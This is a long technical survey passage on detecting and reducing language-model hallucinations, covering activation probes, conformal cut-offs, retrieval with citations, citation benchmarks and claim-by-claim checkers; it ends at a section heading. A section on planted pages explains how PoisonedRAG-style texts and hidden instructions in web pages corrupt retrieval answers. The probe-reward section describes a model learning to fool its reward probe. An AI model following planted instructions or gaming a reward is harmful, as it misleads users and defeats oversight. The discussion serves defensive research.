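| Test | Semantic entropy | Simple probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers (LongFact) | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers (HealthBench) | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers (TriviaQA) | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
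| Maths problems (MATH) | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The comparison puts semantic entropy at some disadvantage on long answers. Obeso and colleagues stopped the text just before each detail and sampled ten continuations, which can differ without any of them being false, whereas Farquhar and colleagues had turned each claim into questions. The trivia results also make every method look better, because the test included only questions that the model had answered correctly in all five attempts or incorrectly in all five.

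The maths result is the most surprising, since the probes were trained only on factual details. They may have picked up a more general sign that an answer is going wrong. But their advantage over sampling is less consistent in maths. For the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy scored slightly higher than the simple probe (0.852 against 0.845).

A detector with an AUC of 0.90 can still raise many false alarms. On long factual answers, the probe with adapters caught 72 percent of the hallucinated details at a setting that also flagged 10 percent of the correct ones. If an answer contained 100 details and 10 were false, the probe would flag about seven false details and nine true ones, so more than half of its warnings would be mistaken. Obeso and colleagues consider this too unreliable for real products.

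Probes take little computation to run, though. The simple probe adds almost none, because the model has already computed the activations, and it leaves the model's output unchanged. Adapters can worsen the output. When the team trained them without restrictions, the 8-billion-parameter model's score on a standard knowledge test fell from 71 to 63 percent. Adding a penalty for departing from the original model's probabilities prevented this drop and barely affected detection.

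Labelling is the main expense, but labels made for one model also work for others. A probe for Mistral Small 24B did about as well when trained on text from Llama 3.1 8B as when trained on Mistral's own text. Probes can also check another model's text if someone runs it through the probe's own model, though AUC typically falls by 0.02 to 0.04. In principle, this method could check a commercial model's answers. However, the probes were less accurate on text from larger models, perhaps because it contains correct facts that the probe's model lacks.

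Probes trained on short answers, which are much easier to label, perform worse on long answers than probes trained on long ones. Their AUC stayed about 0.10 lower, however many training examples they had.

These experiments used five open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Outsiders cannot repeat them on the leading commercial models, because reading activations requires access to a model's internals. Pesaranghader and Li recommend monitoring activations mainly for in-house teams. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) reports better results from probes that are small neural networks, which can detect patterns that a weighted sum misses.

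Unlike semantic entropy, a probe can in principle catch an error that a model makes every time, because it learns from labeled examples instead of disagreement among the model's answers. But it needs some difference in the activations between errors and correct answers, and there may be none if training has instilled a false belief so thoroughly that it resembles genuine knowledge internally. Probes for invented details also have trouble with false statements about real things, such as a claim that a real scientist was elected to a real academy when no such election took place.

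### Abstaining or searching

The simplest way to use a warning is to stop the answer and output "I don't know" instead. Obeso and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.3 70B on SimpleQA, stopping whenever any token scored above 0.5. The table gives results per 100 questions, calculated from their figures.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 21.2 | 54.9 | 23.9 | −33.6 |
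| Stop above 0.5 | 9.6 | 9.5 | 80.9 | 0.2 |

The probe prevented more than four-fifths of the wrong answers, but also more than half of the right ones. Only about half of the remaining answers were right. Using the probe is therefore barely better than declining every question if each wrong answer loses one point, and much worse if each loses three.

Software can also respond to a warning by searching for a document. This seems a better use of an unreliable signal, because a false alarm adds only some time and computation. It does not help with errors that produce no warning. A model that confidently names last year's prime minister needs a search, but it may give the same answer every time and the name is certainly familiar, so there may be no warning. Questions whose answers change over time should probably trigger a search even without one.

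### Steering activations and decoding

Developers can also try to change the answer while the model is producing it. Inference-time intervention, which Li and colleagues proposed in 2023, starts by comparing activations on true and false statements. This gives a direction *v* that tends to separate the two. During generation, the software shifts selected activations in that direction:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

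The number α sets the strength of the shift, which has no effect if it is too small and degrades the text if it is too large. The method can help when a model has stored the right answer but tends to repeat a popular misconception. It cannot add a birthday that is missing from the weights, though it may make the model more likely to decline to answer.

DoLa, short for "decoding by contrasting layers", leaves the activations alone and changes how the software picks the next token. It calculates two sets of probabilities, one from the final layer and one from an earlier layer. Among the tokens that the final layer considers plausible, it favours those whose probability has grown the most:

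score = ln(final probability) − ln(earlier probability)

Suppose a model is completing a sentence about where Dante was born. An earlier layer gives Rome 30 percent and Florence 5 percent, since Rome is the more common word in such sentences. The final layer gives Rome 40 percent and Florence 35 percent. Ordinary decoding would favour Rome, but DoLa scores Rome at 0.29 and Florence at 1.95, so it picks Florence. The method relies on the later layers adding the relevant fact. If the model has no such fact, the token that gained most may only be a more specific guess.

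Both methods need access to a model's internal calculations, so researchers have developed them on open models. Users of commercial models cannot apply them.

### Using probes as a training reward

A signal too weak to decide individual cases may still be useful in training, where its errors partly average out over many examples. Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, tested this in *Features as Rewards* (2026) using Gemma 3 12B, a small open model.

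One probe finds the factual claims in a long answer, and a second estimates how likely each is to be false. When the second probe flags a claim, the software prompts the model to keep, retract or correct it. Two more probes score the response, one for retractions and one for corrections, and these scores are the rewards in reinforcement learning. The training labels for all four probes came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which used web search to check the claims.

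Scoring the first 300 training steps with the probes cost about $3,800. Using Gemini directly as the judge would have cost about $344,000, roughly 90 times as much.

Prasad and colleagues report 58 percent fewer hallucinations than in the original model, but this result is for the whole system, including probes that monitor each answer and selection of the best of 32 attempted corrections. Of the 58 points, only 10 come from the trained model making fewer errors by itself, and another 13 come from successful corrections and retractions. The remaining 35 come from inserting corrections as the model writes its answer, which reduces errors in the rest of the text. The original model achieved a reduction of about 31 percent without extra training when it had the same monitoring and its own corrections were inserted.

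The trained model's answers contained 63.4 claims on average, compared with 63.6 before training, so it did not improve by saying less. Its scores on standard tests were mostly unchanged. The monitoring still missed 44 percent of the hallucinations, and the system failed to correct or retract 42 percent of those it caught.

The main danger of this approach is that a model may learn to score well on the probe without becoming more accurate. If the probe reads the activations of the model being trained, training can change them until the probe scores an invented date like a known one. Developers could then no longer use the probe as a reward or to detect when the model does not know.

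Prasad and colleagues therefore ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, which reads the new model's text, so the new model can influence the score only through what it writes. It could still learn phrasings that fool the probe, but Gemini, which judged the final results separately, also found that the corrections improved during training. This is good evidence that the gains were not just evasion, although Gemini had also supplied the training labels, so this check would not reveal Gemini's own mistakes. Training also lasted only 360 steps, and Prasad and colleagues accept that evasion could become easier than improvement with more training.

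### Cut-offs with a guarantee

Semantic entropy and probes both produce a score, and someone has to set the cut-off at which an answer is too risky. Conformal methods use data to set this cut-off to limit the error rate. They can use any score, including one based only on a model's output, so they also work with commercial models.

Suppose developers want the chance of a wrong answer to be at most *α*. They collect *n* questions with known answers, which they did not use to train the probe, and run the system on them. They then make the cut-off stricter until:

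(number of wrong answers the system still gives + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ *α*

With 1,000 questions and a limit of 10 percent, the system may give at most 99 wrong answers. The guarantee is that for a new question:

probability of giving a wrong answer ≤ *α*

This holds even if the score is poorly calibrated, but it assumes that the new question and the *n* earlier ones are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Questions drawn at random from the same collection meet this condition. The new question is then no more likely to cause an error than any of the others, and the added 1 accounts for the possibility that it does.

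The guarantee limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system declines, so it can hold even when many of the answers given are wrong. In the SimpleQA experiment with Llama 3.3 70B, the monitored system gave wrong answers to 9.5 percent of the questions. With enough test questions, the cut-off used there would satisfy a 10 percent limit. But the system declined 81 percent of the questions, and about half of the answers it gave were wrong.

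For long answers, developers can delete claims whose risk scores exceed a cut-off. For each of *n* checked answers, they find the least strict cut-off that removes every false claim. They sort these cut-offs from least to most strict and use the one at position (1 − *α*)(*n* + 1), rounded up. With 99 answers and a limit *α* of 10 percent, this is the 90th. If exchangeability holds, at least 90 percent of new answers will contain no false claims after the deletions.

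Meeting the guarantee can require removing a lot of text. If an answer has 60 claims, six of them false, and the probe catches each false claim independently, it must catch each with a probability of about 98 percent to remove all six 90 percent of the time. The best probe for Llama 3.3 70B caught 72 percent of false details while flagging 10 percent of the true ones, so the cut-off would have to be much stricter and would delete many more true claims. Even a score that can't distinguish true claims from false ones could meet the guarantee if the cut-off were strict enough to delete nearly everything.

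The guarantee also limits only the error rate averaged over all questions, not the rate for each kind of question. If four-fifths of users ask about well-known subjects and get wrong answers 5 percent of the time, the other fifth can get wrong answers 30 percent of the time and the average will still meet a 10 percent limit. Exchangeability fails when users ask about things the test questions did not cover, such as events after the model's cutoff. Developers can recalibrate with recent questions from real users, but they need correct answers to those questions. If they use an automatic system like the one that labelled details for Obeso and colleagues, which missed about a fifth of the planted errors, the limit applies only to the errors that system can find.

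## Answering from retrieved documents and citing them

Retrieval can make answers more accurate and easier to verify. For example, a model given the right table can copy the energy content of coal coke instead of recalling it, and a reader can check the answer against the same table. These benefits depend on the search finding the right document, the model using it correctly, and the citation leading to a passage that supports the answer.

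### From a question to a cited answer

Before anyone asks a question, the software splits a collection of documents into short passages and builds an index of them. When someone asks a question, the software or the model writes a search query. This is easy for "How much heat does a ton of coal coke give off?", but a follow-up such as "And charcoal?" makes a poor query unless the model adds context from the conversation.

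Keyword search favours passages that contain the words of the query, especially rare words, so it works well for names and part numbers. Vector search uses a separate model to convert the query and every passage into vectors, and then compares them:

similarity = (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| |*d*|)

Here *q* is the query's vector, *d* is the passage's, and |*q*| and |*d*| are their lengths. The similarity is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction. Vector search can match "heat content" with "energy value" even though they share no words. But it may rank a passage on petroleum coke above one on coal coke because the subjects are similar. Many systems combine the two methods.

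The software computes the passage vectors in advance, which makes the search fast but crude, because a passage's vector cannot depend on the question. Many systems therefore send the best results to a reranker, a slower model that processes the question and a passage together and scores how well they match. The software then copies the top few passages, each with a label, into the language model's input, along with an instruction to answer from the passages and cite their labels.

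The model then predicts one token at a time, as usual. Attention lets it copy "24.8" from the passage into its answer. It predicts the citation label after the sentence in the same way, so unless developers add a check, it can cite passage 3 for a claim that only passage 2 supports, or that no passage supports.

### Adding search to a finished model or training with it

The simplest approach adds retrieved passages at answer time without changing the model's weights. It works with any model, and the documents can change daily. But the model may never have learned what to do when the passages are irrelevant or contradict one another.

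Lewis and colleagues at Facebook, whose 2020 paper gave retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) its name, trained part of the search together with the model. For a question *x*, an answer *y* and retrieved passages *z*, one version of their system computes:

*p*(*y* | *x*) = Σ *p*(*z* | *x*) · *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*)

Suppose someone asks where Dante was born. The search assigns a probability of 0.8 to a biography of Dante and 0.2 to a guidebook to Rome. The model outputs "Florence" with probability 0.9 when given the biography and 0.1 when given the guidebook. The total probability of "Florence" is therefore 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Training can raise this total by making the model better at using the biography or by increasing the biography's search probability, without anyone labelling the right passage.

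DeepMind's RETRO, from 2021, retrieves text during pretraining. It splits the training text into chunks, finds similar chunks in a large database and feeds the matches into the model through additional attention layers. The model can then predict many facts from the retrieved text, so it has less need to store them. DeepMind reported results comparable to those of much larger models.

Later developers mostly kept an ordinary transformer and trained it to use a search engine as a tool. The model writes a query, the software adds the results to the input, and the model answers, opens a page or searches again. Search-R1, an open example from 2025, trains this behaviour by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers. It leaves the retrieved text out of the training loss, so the model learns to search and use what it finds, but not to imitate web pages.

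A model trained this way can recover from a bad query by trying another. But rewarding only the final answer does little to improve citations, because a model that has memorized Dante's birthplace will earn the full reward even if it retrieves and cites an irrelevant page.

### When the search does not find the answer

Finding the right documents can be harder than using them. Mirac Suzgun and colleagues at Stanford University and Together AI gave six popular models web-search tools and asked them questions about the news. According to *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the models were weakest at finding the relevant reports. Even a model that summarises perfectly would answer incorrectly if its search returned outdated coverage.

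Some evidence that better documents help comes from political fact-checking. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had rated over 18 years. The models had to predict which of six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", PolitiFact gave each claim. They struggled, but curated evidence could help. However, someone has to select that evidence, and search is meant to automate that task. The test is also harsh because the difference between neighbouring ratings can be a matter of judgement.

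A passage can be on the right subject and still not answer the question. In *Sufficient Context* (2024), Joren and colleagues call retrieved text sufficient if it contains enough information for a definite answer. They had a language model judge this from the question and the text, without the correct answer. The large models they tested did well when the text was sufficient, but often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining when it was not. For example, if a passage mentions only that a little-known poet studied in Bologna, a model asked for his birthplace may answer "Bologna".

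Those models are now old, but Wei and colleagues later found a similar pattern in Llama 3.1 8B. Before TruthRL training, giving the model documents made it answer more often but did not reduce its share of wrong answers. TruthRL training then cut that share by about two-thirds when the model had documents, so developers who add retrieval still need to train the model to abstain.

When the retrieved text is insufficient, a model can often supply the missing fact from its weights, so always abstaining would be too cautious. Joren and colleagues therefore combined a judgement of whether the text is sufficient with the model's confidence to decide whether it should answer.

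### When documents and stored knowledge disagree

A retrieved document may contradict what the model has learned, and the model may then keep to its memorised answer, as *Memory vs. Context?* found. Whether it should do so depends on how reliable the document is. If a document is right with probability *d* and the model's memory with probability *m*, and their errors are independent, then when exactly one of them is right:

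odds that it is the document = *d*(1 − *m*) / (*m*(1 − *d*))

Suppose a model's memory is right 70 percent of the time. If it disagrees with an official table that is right 95 percent of the time, the table is about 8 times as likely to be correct. If it disagrees with an anonymous web page that is right half the time, the memory is more than twice as likely to be correct. Always trusting the document is therefore sensible for a hospital's own drug guidelines but risky for the open web.

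The value of *m* also drops when the facts change, for example when a new prime minister takes over, and the weights contain no sign of the change. Developers can include today's date and the date of each document in the input, so that the model can at least infer that its memory is older.

Models usually make good use of short, reliable documents, as Hu and colleagues found when they put the scientists' profiles in the prompt. The open web is harder because a search may return outdated pages, copied mistakes and text written to mislead a model.

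### Planted pages

An attacker can try to corrupt a system's answers by getting a false page into its search results. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) demonstrated a simple way to do this. Each planted text contained a copy of the target question, which made the search rank it highly, followed by a passage supporting a false answer. A handful of these texts per question was usually enough to change the answer, even in a very large database.

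False text in training data affects a model only after developers collect it and train on it, whereas a planted page can affect answers as soon as a search engine indexes it. The planted page's effect is also easier to undo, because removing the page from the index keeps it out of later answers. Some pages contain hidden instructions, such as to recommend a product, instead of false facts. A model may follow these instructions because it receives the user's request and the web page as one stream of tokens.

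Restricting the search to vetted sources is the most direct protection, but it leaves out much of what people ask about. Another protection is to require several sources to agree. If three pages are each wrong 10 percent of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong only 0.1 percent of the time, but if two of them copied the third, that figure rises to 10 percent. The software therefore has to check where the pages got their information, because counting matching pages doesn't show whether they are independent.

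### Questions about public life

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (October 2026) reports on the organisation's ten-week test of chatbots. The 22 questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff marked the answers by hand for factual accuracy, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance and not amplifying misinformation.

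The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately, and none repeated the core misinformation surrounding the more sensitive ones. These results are encouraging, although reliable sources on these subjects are easy to find and the test did not include planted pages.

Most of the errors were less obvious. Chatbots sometimes presented outdated figures or policies as current. Several also gave rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all four nations. A retrieval system can easily make this mistake, because an official page about England may fully answer the question for England without mentioning Scotland. The citation would be real and would support the sentence, but a reader in Scotland would still get the wrong rule.

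Full Fact also found that the chatbots were inconsistent in how openly they attributed claims to sources. In one case, a chatbot abandoned a coherent answer. Asking a small set of questions every day is a good way to find such lapses, but 22 questions are too few to estimate how often they occur across public life.

### Opening the sources that models cite

In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested whether the sources that models cite support the models' claims. They wanted a harder test than short factual questions, which search has made easy. They note that GPT-5 with reasoning and web search answers 95.1 percent of SimpleQA questions correctly, and that about 3 percent of the questions in that test may be faulty.

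HalluHard has 950 opening questions: 250 on legal cases, 250 on research, 250 on medical guidelines and 200 on programming. Half of the research questions come from papers with 5 to 30 citations and half from papers with more than 1,000. After each of the model's first two answers, another model writes a follow-up question based on the conversation, so each conversation has three turns. Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources in the text.

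For law, research and medicine, the judging system extracts individual claims with their citations. It searches for each source in up to five rounds, opens web pages and PDFs, and selects the most relevant text, up to about 1,500 words. The language model GPT-5-mini then checks whether the source exists and matches the citation, and whether it supports the claim. A claim counts as hallucinated if it fails either check.

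In one example, a model correctly cited the SimpleQA paper but claimed that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge, although the paper requires answers that do not change over time. Someone who checked only the title and authors would have missed the error.

Programming answers rarely cite sources, so the judge checks them for packages, functions and arguments that do not exist. If it finds even one, the whole answer counts as hallucinated.

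To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues used 100 questions in each of the three fields with citations and sampled up to five claims per answer. They used all 200 programming questions. The table gives hallucination rates in percent, averaged over the three turns.

| | Legal cases | Research | Medical guidelines | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
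| The same, with search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| The same, with search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |

Search halved Claude Opus 4.5's average error rate, with most of the improvement in research and medicine. But with search, GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on legal cases and Claude did slightly worse on programming. The averages should be read with care because they combine the share of claims that are false with the share of programs that contain at least one error.

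These rates are far higher than in ordinary use because the questions concern specialised subjects and the models must support their claims with precise sources. Without search, a model has to recall both what a paper found and how to cite it. The models date from late 2025, and newer ones may well do better. GPT-5 had an average rate of 71.8 percent without reasoning or search, while GPT-5.2, released four months later, had a rate of 58.8 percent under the same conditions.

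### What search fixes and what it leaves

For research questions, Fan and colleagues report faulty references separately from claims that the cited source did not support. With search, Claude's faulty references fell from 38.6 to 7.0 percent of claims, and its unsupported claims fell from 83.9 to 29.5 percent. For GPT-5.2 Thinking, faulty references fell from 28.1 to 6.4 percent and unsupported claims from 73.8 to 51.6 percent.

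These figures overlap because a nonexistent source cannot support a claim. Subtracting the rate of faulty references from the total hallucination rate gives the share of claims that cite a real source correctly but misstate its contents. The last two columns of the next table are calculated this way, as percentages of all claims.

| | Faulty reference | Correct reference, unsupported claim | Correct reference, supported claim |
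|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6 | 45.4 | 16.0 |
| The same, with search | 7.0 | 22.6 | 70.4 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1 | 47.2 | 24.7 |
| The same, with search | 6.4 | 46.2 | 47.4 |

Search removed most of GPT-5.2's faulty references but barely changed the share of its claims that misused a real source. Nearly half of its claims with correct references still lacked support from the cited source, compared with about a quarter of Claude's.

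Fan and colleagues suggest that access to the text explains much of this. Many papers exist mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results, so a model could cite a paper after seeing only a short extract. GPT-5.2 cited more research papers and Claude cited more encyclopaedic sources, so part of Claude's advantage may come from choosing sources that are easier to open. Those sources suit a reader who wants a statement they can check, but someone writing a literature review would want the original study.

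The judge also makes mistakes. On a set of more than 120 claims, it agreed with two postgraduate students' consensus on 97.0 percent of the references, but on only 87.9 percent of the judgements about support, where the students agreed with each other 92.5 percent of the time. These claims all came from ten answers to research questions, so the judge's accuracy on law and medicine is less certain. For legal claims, its instructions are to count partial support as no support, but to pass a claim if a technical fault prevents it from opening the source. The difference between Claude and GPT-5.2 is probably too large for random judging errors to explain, but the exact rates could easily be several points off.

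HalluHard also measures faithfulness to the cited source, not truth, so a true claim can fail and a false one can pass.

### Errors that carry over to later turns

In the three fields with citations, hallucination rates rose as the conversations went on. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the models basing later answers on their own earlier errors, which remain in the input. In research conversations without search, 4 to 20 percent of the incorrect references from the first turn reappeared later. GPT-5.2 without reasoning repeated the largest share, 34 of 166, while Claude Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256.

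Repetition seems too rare to explain the whole increase, although an error can also affect later claims without its reference reappearing. Follow-up questions may also be more specific, and specific facts are rarer in the training text. In programming, the rate fell over the three turns. Those conversations usually narrowed from building something to fixing one function, which gave the model fewer chances to invent code. Someone checking an answer is safer starting a new conversation than asking again in the old one, where the mistake is still in the model's input.

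Reasoning reduced errors in some models, but adding more did not reliably help. On legal cases without search, GPT-5.2 hallucinated 46.4 percent of its claims with no reasoning, 28.8 percent with a little, 33.5 percent with a medium amount and 25.7 percent with the most. Claude Opus 4.5 stayed between 44.7 and 46.2 percent across three reasoning settings. More reasoning generally led to longer answers with more references, and each additional claim could be wrong.

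### Why invented references became rarer

Invented references used to be the more obvious problem. GPT-3.5 invented 55 percent of its references in a 2023 study, but recent models rarely invented any in Queen and Zou's retest.

Claude Opus 4.5's 38.6 percent on HalluHard is not directly comparable with this result, because the two tests count different things. In HalluHard, a reference fails if any detail is wrong, such as the year, even when the paper exists. Half of its research questions come from little-cited papers, and Smith and colleagues found that models produce worse references on subjects with fewer publications. The retest also includes models up to ten months newer. With search, the best configurations in both tests rarely cite something that doesn't exist.

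Misused sources are harder to eliminate than invented references for two reasons. First, Fan and colleagues suggest that paper titles appear all over the web, while the details of a paper's findings usually appear only in its full text. A model therefore has many chances to learn the title and few to learn the findings. Second, references are much easier to check than claims. Software can look up a title in a catalogue in a fraction of a second, but to check a claim it has to find the relevant passage and interpret it correctly. So developers can remove nearly all invented references without making the remaining citations any more accurate.

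Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* reported that in an early test of medical answers, 30 percent of the individual statements made by GPT-4 with retrieval were unsupported. Claude's rate on medical guidelines was close to this, at 29.2 percent, but the two tests used different questions and judges, so the similar rates do not rule out improvement.

Caulfield, in *Differences in link hallucination and source comprehension across different large language models*, describes what it takes to catch one of these errors. He checked a citation to a real 14-month trial of ADHD treatments in primary-school children. The trial compared ordinary community care, closely supervised medication, behavioural treatment and a combination of the last two. He found that higher and more frequent doses of stimulants under medical supervision had worked best, and he considered the use of the study a severe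 misrepresentation.

Even the comparison group in that trial needs explaining, because "community care" usually included stimulants. A reader who took it to mean no medication would misinterpret every difference between the groups. The citation led to a respectable study, which most people would take as confirmation without reading it, whereas an invented reference would at least have led to a dead link.

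### Making citations more precise

Researchers who try to improve citations usually measure two things, following a 2023 benchmark called ALCE:

citation recall = statements that their cited passages fully support / all statements

citation precision = citations that contribute support / all citations

If citations support six of an answer's eight statements, its citation recall is 75 percent, and if nine of its 12 citations are useful, its citation precision is also 75 percent. A model that cites ten pages after every sentence may have high recall, but its precision will be low and a reader will have to search all ten pages.

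One of the simplest ways to improve on this is to have the model copy the relevant passages first and then answer from the copies. This puts the evidence next to the answer in the input, and software can check each quotation by searching for the exact words. DeepMind's 2022 model GopherCite was trained to give a quotation with each answer, and it could decline to answer when a good answer was unlikely. An exact quotation can still mislead, however. For example, a sentence about the children who took more medication in the ADHD trial would not tell a reader what the comparison group received.

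Software can also prevent misquotation. A feature that Anthropic added to its programming interface in 2025 splits documents into sentences, which the model cites by position. The software then copies the cited text from the document, so every quotation matches the source. Readers can also check a specific sentence instead of searching the whole document. The model can still cite the wrong sentence, or draw a conclusion that the right one does not support.

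Developers can go further and train the model on citation quality, for example with a reward that combines the two measures with the accuracy of the answer:

total reward = answer score + λ₁ × citation recall + λ₂ × citation precision

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each measure counts. If they are too high, the model can get a high reward by copying sentences from its sources and leaving out anything that requires combining information from several sources. The reward also depends on a judge that can determine whether a passage supports a claim. In HalluHard, the judge's decisions differed from people's in about one case in eight.

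OpenScholar, a system from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, applies several of these ideas to scientific questions. It searches a large store of open-access papers, reranks the passages and writes a draft with citations. The model then criticises its draft, searches again for missing information and revises the text. A final step looks for statements that still need a citation. Its developers reported that its citations were about as accurate as those of human experts. Because the system searches the full text of papers, it avoids the trouble that the models in HalluHard had with PDFs. However, it cannot search papers behind a paywall.

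### Whether the model used the source it cites

A model can cite a document that supports its statement without having used that document to produce the statement. Asked for Dante's birthplace, it may answer "Florence" from its weights and then cite the first retrieved page that mentions it. A reader can still check the fact on that page, but whether the model used the page matters when documents change. If a developer corrects a rule in a company's handbook, a model that answers from the handbook will give the new rule, while one that answers from its weights will give the old rule and may cite the corrected page for it.

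One can test this by removing the cited text and seeing whether the answer changes. *SelfCite* (2025) turned the test into a training signal for long documents. For each statement, the software computes:

reward = ln *p*(statement | cited text only) − ln *p*(statement | everything except the cited text)

The reward is high if the cited text is enough to produce the statement and the model could not easily have produced it without that text. Suppose a statement has a probability of 0.60 given only the cited sentence and 0.06 given everything except that sentence. The reward is ln 0.60 − ln 0.06, or about 2.3. If the probability without the cited sentence is instead 0.55, because the model has memorised the fact, the reward is about 0.09. The probabilities all come from the model, so the method needs no human labels.

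The test can miss a citation to a passage the model used. If two passages contain the same fact, removing one changes little, since the model can rely on the other. Citing both would solve this but make the answer longer. A high reward also doesn't show that the cited text justifies the statement. If a model wrongly gives Bologna as a poet's birthplace because a passage says he studied there, a citation to that passage would correctly identify the model's source, but the passage wouldn't support the answer.

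## Checking answers claim by claim and training on the result

Claim checking splits an answer into single factual claims and tests each one, cited or not, against evidence from a search, whereas citation checking compares one statement with one source. Researchers developed claim checking to measure the accuracy of long answers, which usually mix true and false statements. Some now also use the results to train models, but a model trained this way can learn to exploit any mistake the checker makes regularly.

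### The procedure

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, set the pattern for later checkers. They asked models for short biographies and found that whole sentences were too large to mark, because 40 percent of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. A typical checker now works in five steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into claims. "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California" contains a founder, a year and a place.
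2. The model makes each claim self-contained. Nobody can check "His notable film credits include *The Game*" without knowing that "his" refers to the actor Lanny Flaherty.
3. The software searches for evidence, either in a fixed collection such as Wikipedia or on the web.
4. A language model judges whether the evidence supports the claim.
5. The software combines the judgements into a score.

FActScore skips the second step, takes its evidence from Wikipedia and reports only precision, averaged over the answers in which the model did not abstain:

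precision = supported claims / all claims

SAFE, a checker from 2024, rewrites vague claims, searches Google and also measures recall. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, use its formulas for a checker of their own:

recall = min(supported claims / *K*, 1)

F1@*K* = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here *K* is the number of supported claims that a complete answer should contain. An answer with no supported claims scores 0.

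Suppose one answer makes 20 claims, of which 16 have support, and another makes only five, all with support.

| | Precision | F1 at *K* = 5 | F1 at *K* = 10 | F1 at *K* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 of 20 supported | 80% | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| 5 of 5 supported | 100% | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.40 |

The short answer has higher precision, although the long one contains 11 more supported facts. A model can also raise its precision just by stopping early. Min and colleagues found more errors in the later parts of biographies, probably because models put widely known facts first and because early errors lead to later ones.

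F1 favours the long answer if *K* is 7 or more, so the result depends on the choice of *K*. Song and colleagues set *K* to the median number of claims in the tested models' answers to the same kind of question. This is practical, but it defines a complete answer by how much current models write, which may have little to do with how much the question requires.

Researchers at Meta still used VeriScore, the checker by Song and colleagues, in the July 2026 revision of a paper on training for factual accuracy. *OpenFActScore* (2025) is an open-source version of the original FActScore method. Other current checkers rely mainly on a general-purpose model, including the judge in HalluHard and Gemini with web search, which Prasad and colleagues used to label claims.

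### How checkers go wrong

Splitting an answer into claims can distort its score before any search takes place. SAFE split a remark about Longwood House into four claims: that it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best Napoleonic museums, and one of the best in the world. The remark therefore counted four times, and two of the claims are opinions. SAFE also extracted the claim "3.2 is a number". Song and colleagues' method skips opinions, advice and fiction, and human raters preferred its lists of claims to SAFE's in 93 percent of comparisons.

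Some statements lose their meaning when split into separate claims. One example is the statement that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct. A checker that verified only its parts would miss an error in the link between them. The scores also weight every claim equally, so a wrong drug dose lowers the score as much as a wrong film title.

Missing evidence is a larger problem. Song and colleagues had people compare 320 claims with search results. The results supported 55 percent of the claims, contradicted 3 percent and were inconclusive for the other 42 percent. VeriScore counts contradicted and inconclusive claims together as unsupported. A "hallucination rate" based on this count therefore mostly reflects claims that the search left unresolved, some of which are true.

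*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) describes two errors that SAFE made because it used only the short extracts on Google's results page. It marked the claim that Antonio Gasalla appeared in numerous plays as unsupported, although several paragraphs of his Wikipedia page confirm it. Misleading extracts also caused it to accept a claim that the film *City of God* had received 50 Academy Award nominations. The paper proposes BAFE, a checker that makes one search per claim instead of five and processes the results more carefully. BAFE's verdicts matched human judgments more often than SAFE's did.

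A judge can also share the mistakes of the model it checks. When Min and colleagues had ChatGPT judge its own biographies without any documents, it estimated their precision at 90.1 percent, compared with 58.3 percent when people judged them. Giving it passages from Wikipedia lowered its estimate to 65.1 percent. ChatGPT has changed greatly since then, but a judge whose weights contain the same false fact as the answer still has no basis for rejecting it unless it is given evidence.

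Min and colleagues report that their best automatic checkers came within 2 percentage points of the human score. That figure describes the average, and judgements of single claims can be much less accurate. Suppose 80 of 100 claims are true, and a checker wrongly rejects eight true claims and wrongly accepts eight false ones. The measured precision is still exactly 80 percent, despite 16 wrong judgements. In Min and colleagues' tests, ChatGPT was better at judging single claims, but a checker based on a small Llama model often estimated the average better because its errors went in both directions. Errors that cancel out do little harm when ranking models, but they can mislead someone trying to correct a particular answer.

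Human annotators do not always agree with each other either. In Min and colleagues' study, pairs of annotators agreed on 88 to 96 percent of the claims in model-written biographies, depending on the model. In a sample of 50 claims from Song and colleagues' study, all three annotators agreed on 82 percent, even though they saw the same search results.

Agreement can be lower for questions people actually ask. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report published with the model, describes a grader with web access that checked answers to prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations. It agreed with people on 75 percent of claims. OpenAI's staff examined the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to find more real errors than the people did. That is plausible, since checking an unfamiliar claim is tedious, but the staff were assessing their own tool. HalluHard's judge reached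 88 percent agreement on the narrower task of deciding whether a cited source supports a claim.

### Training on ranked answers

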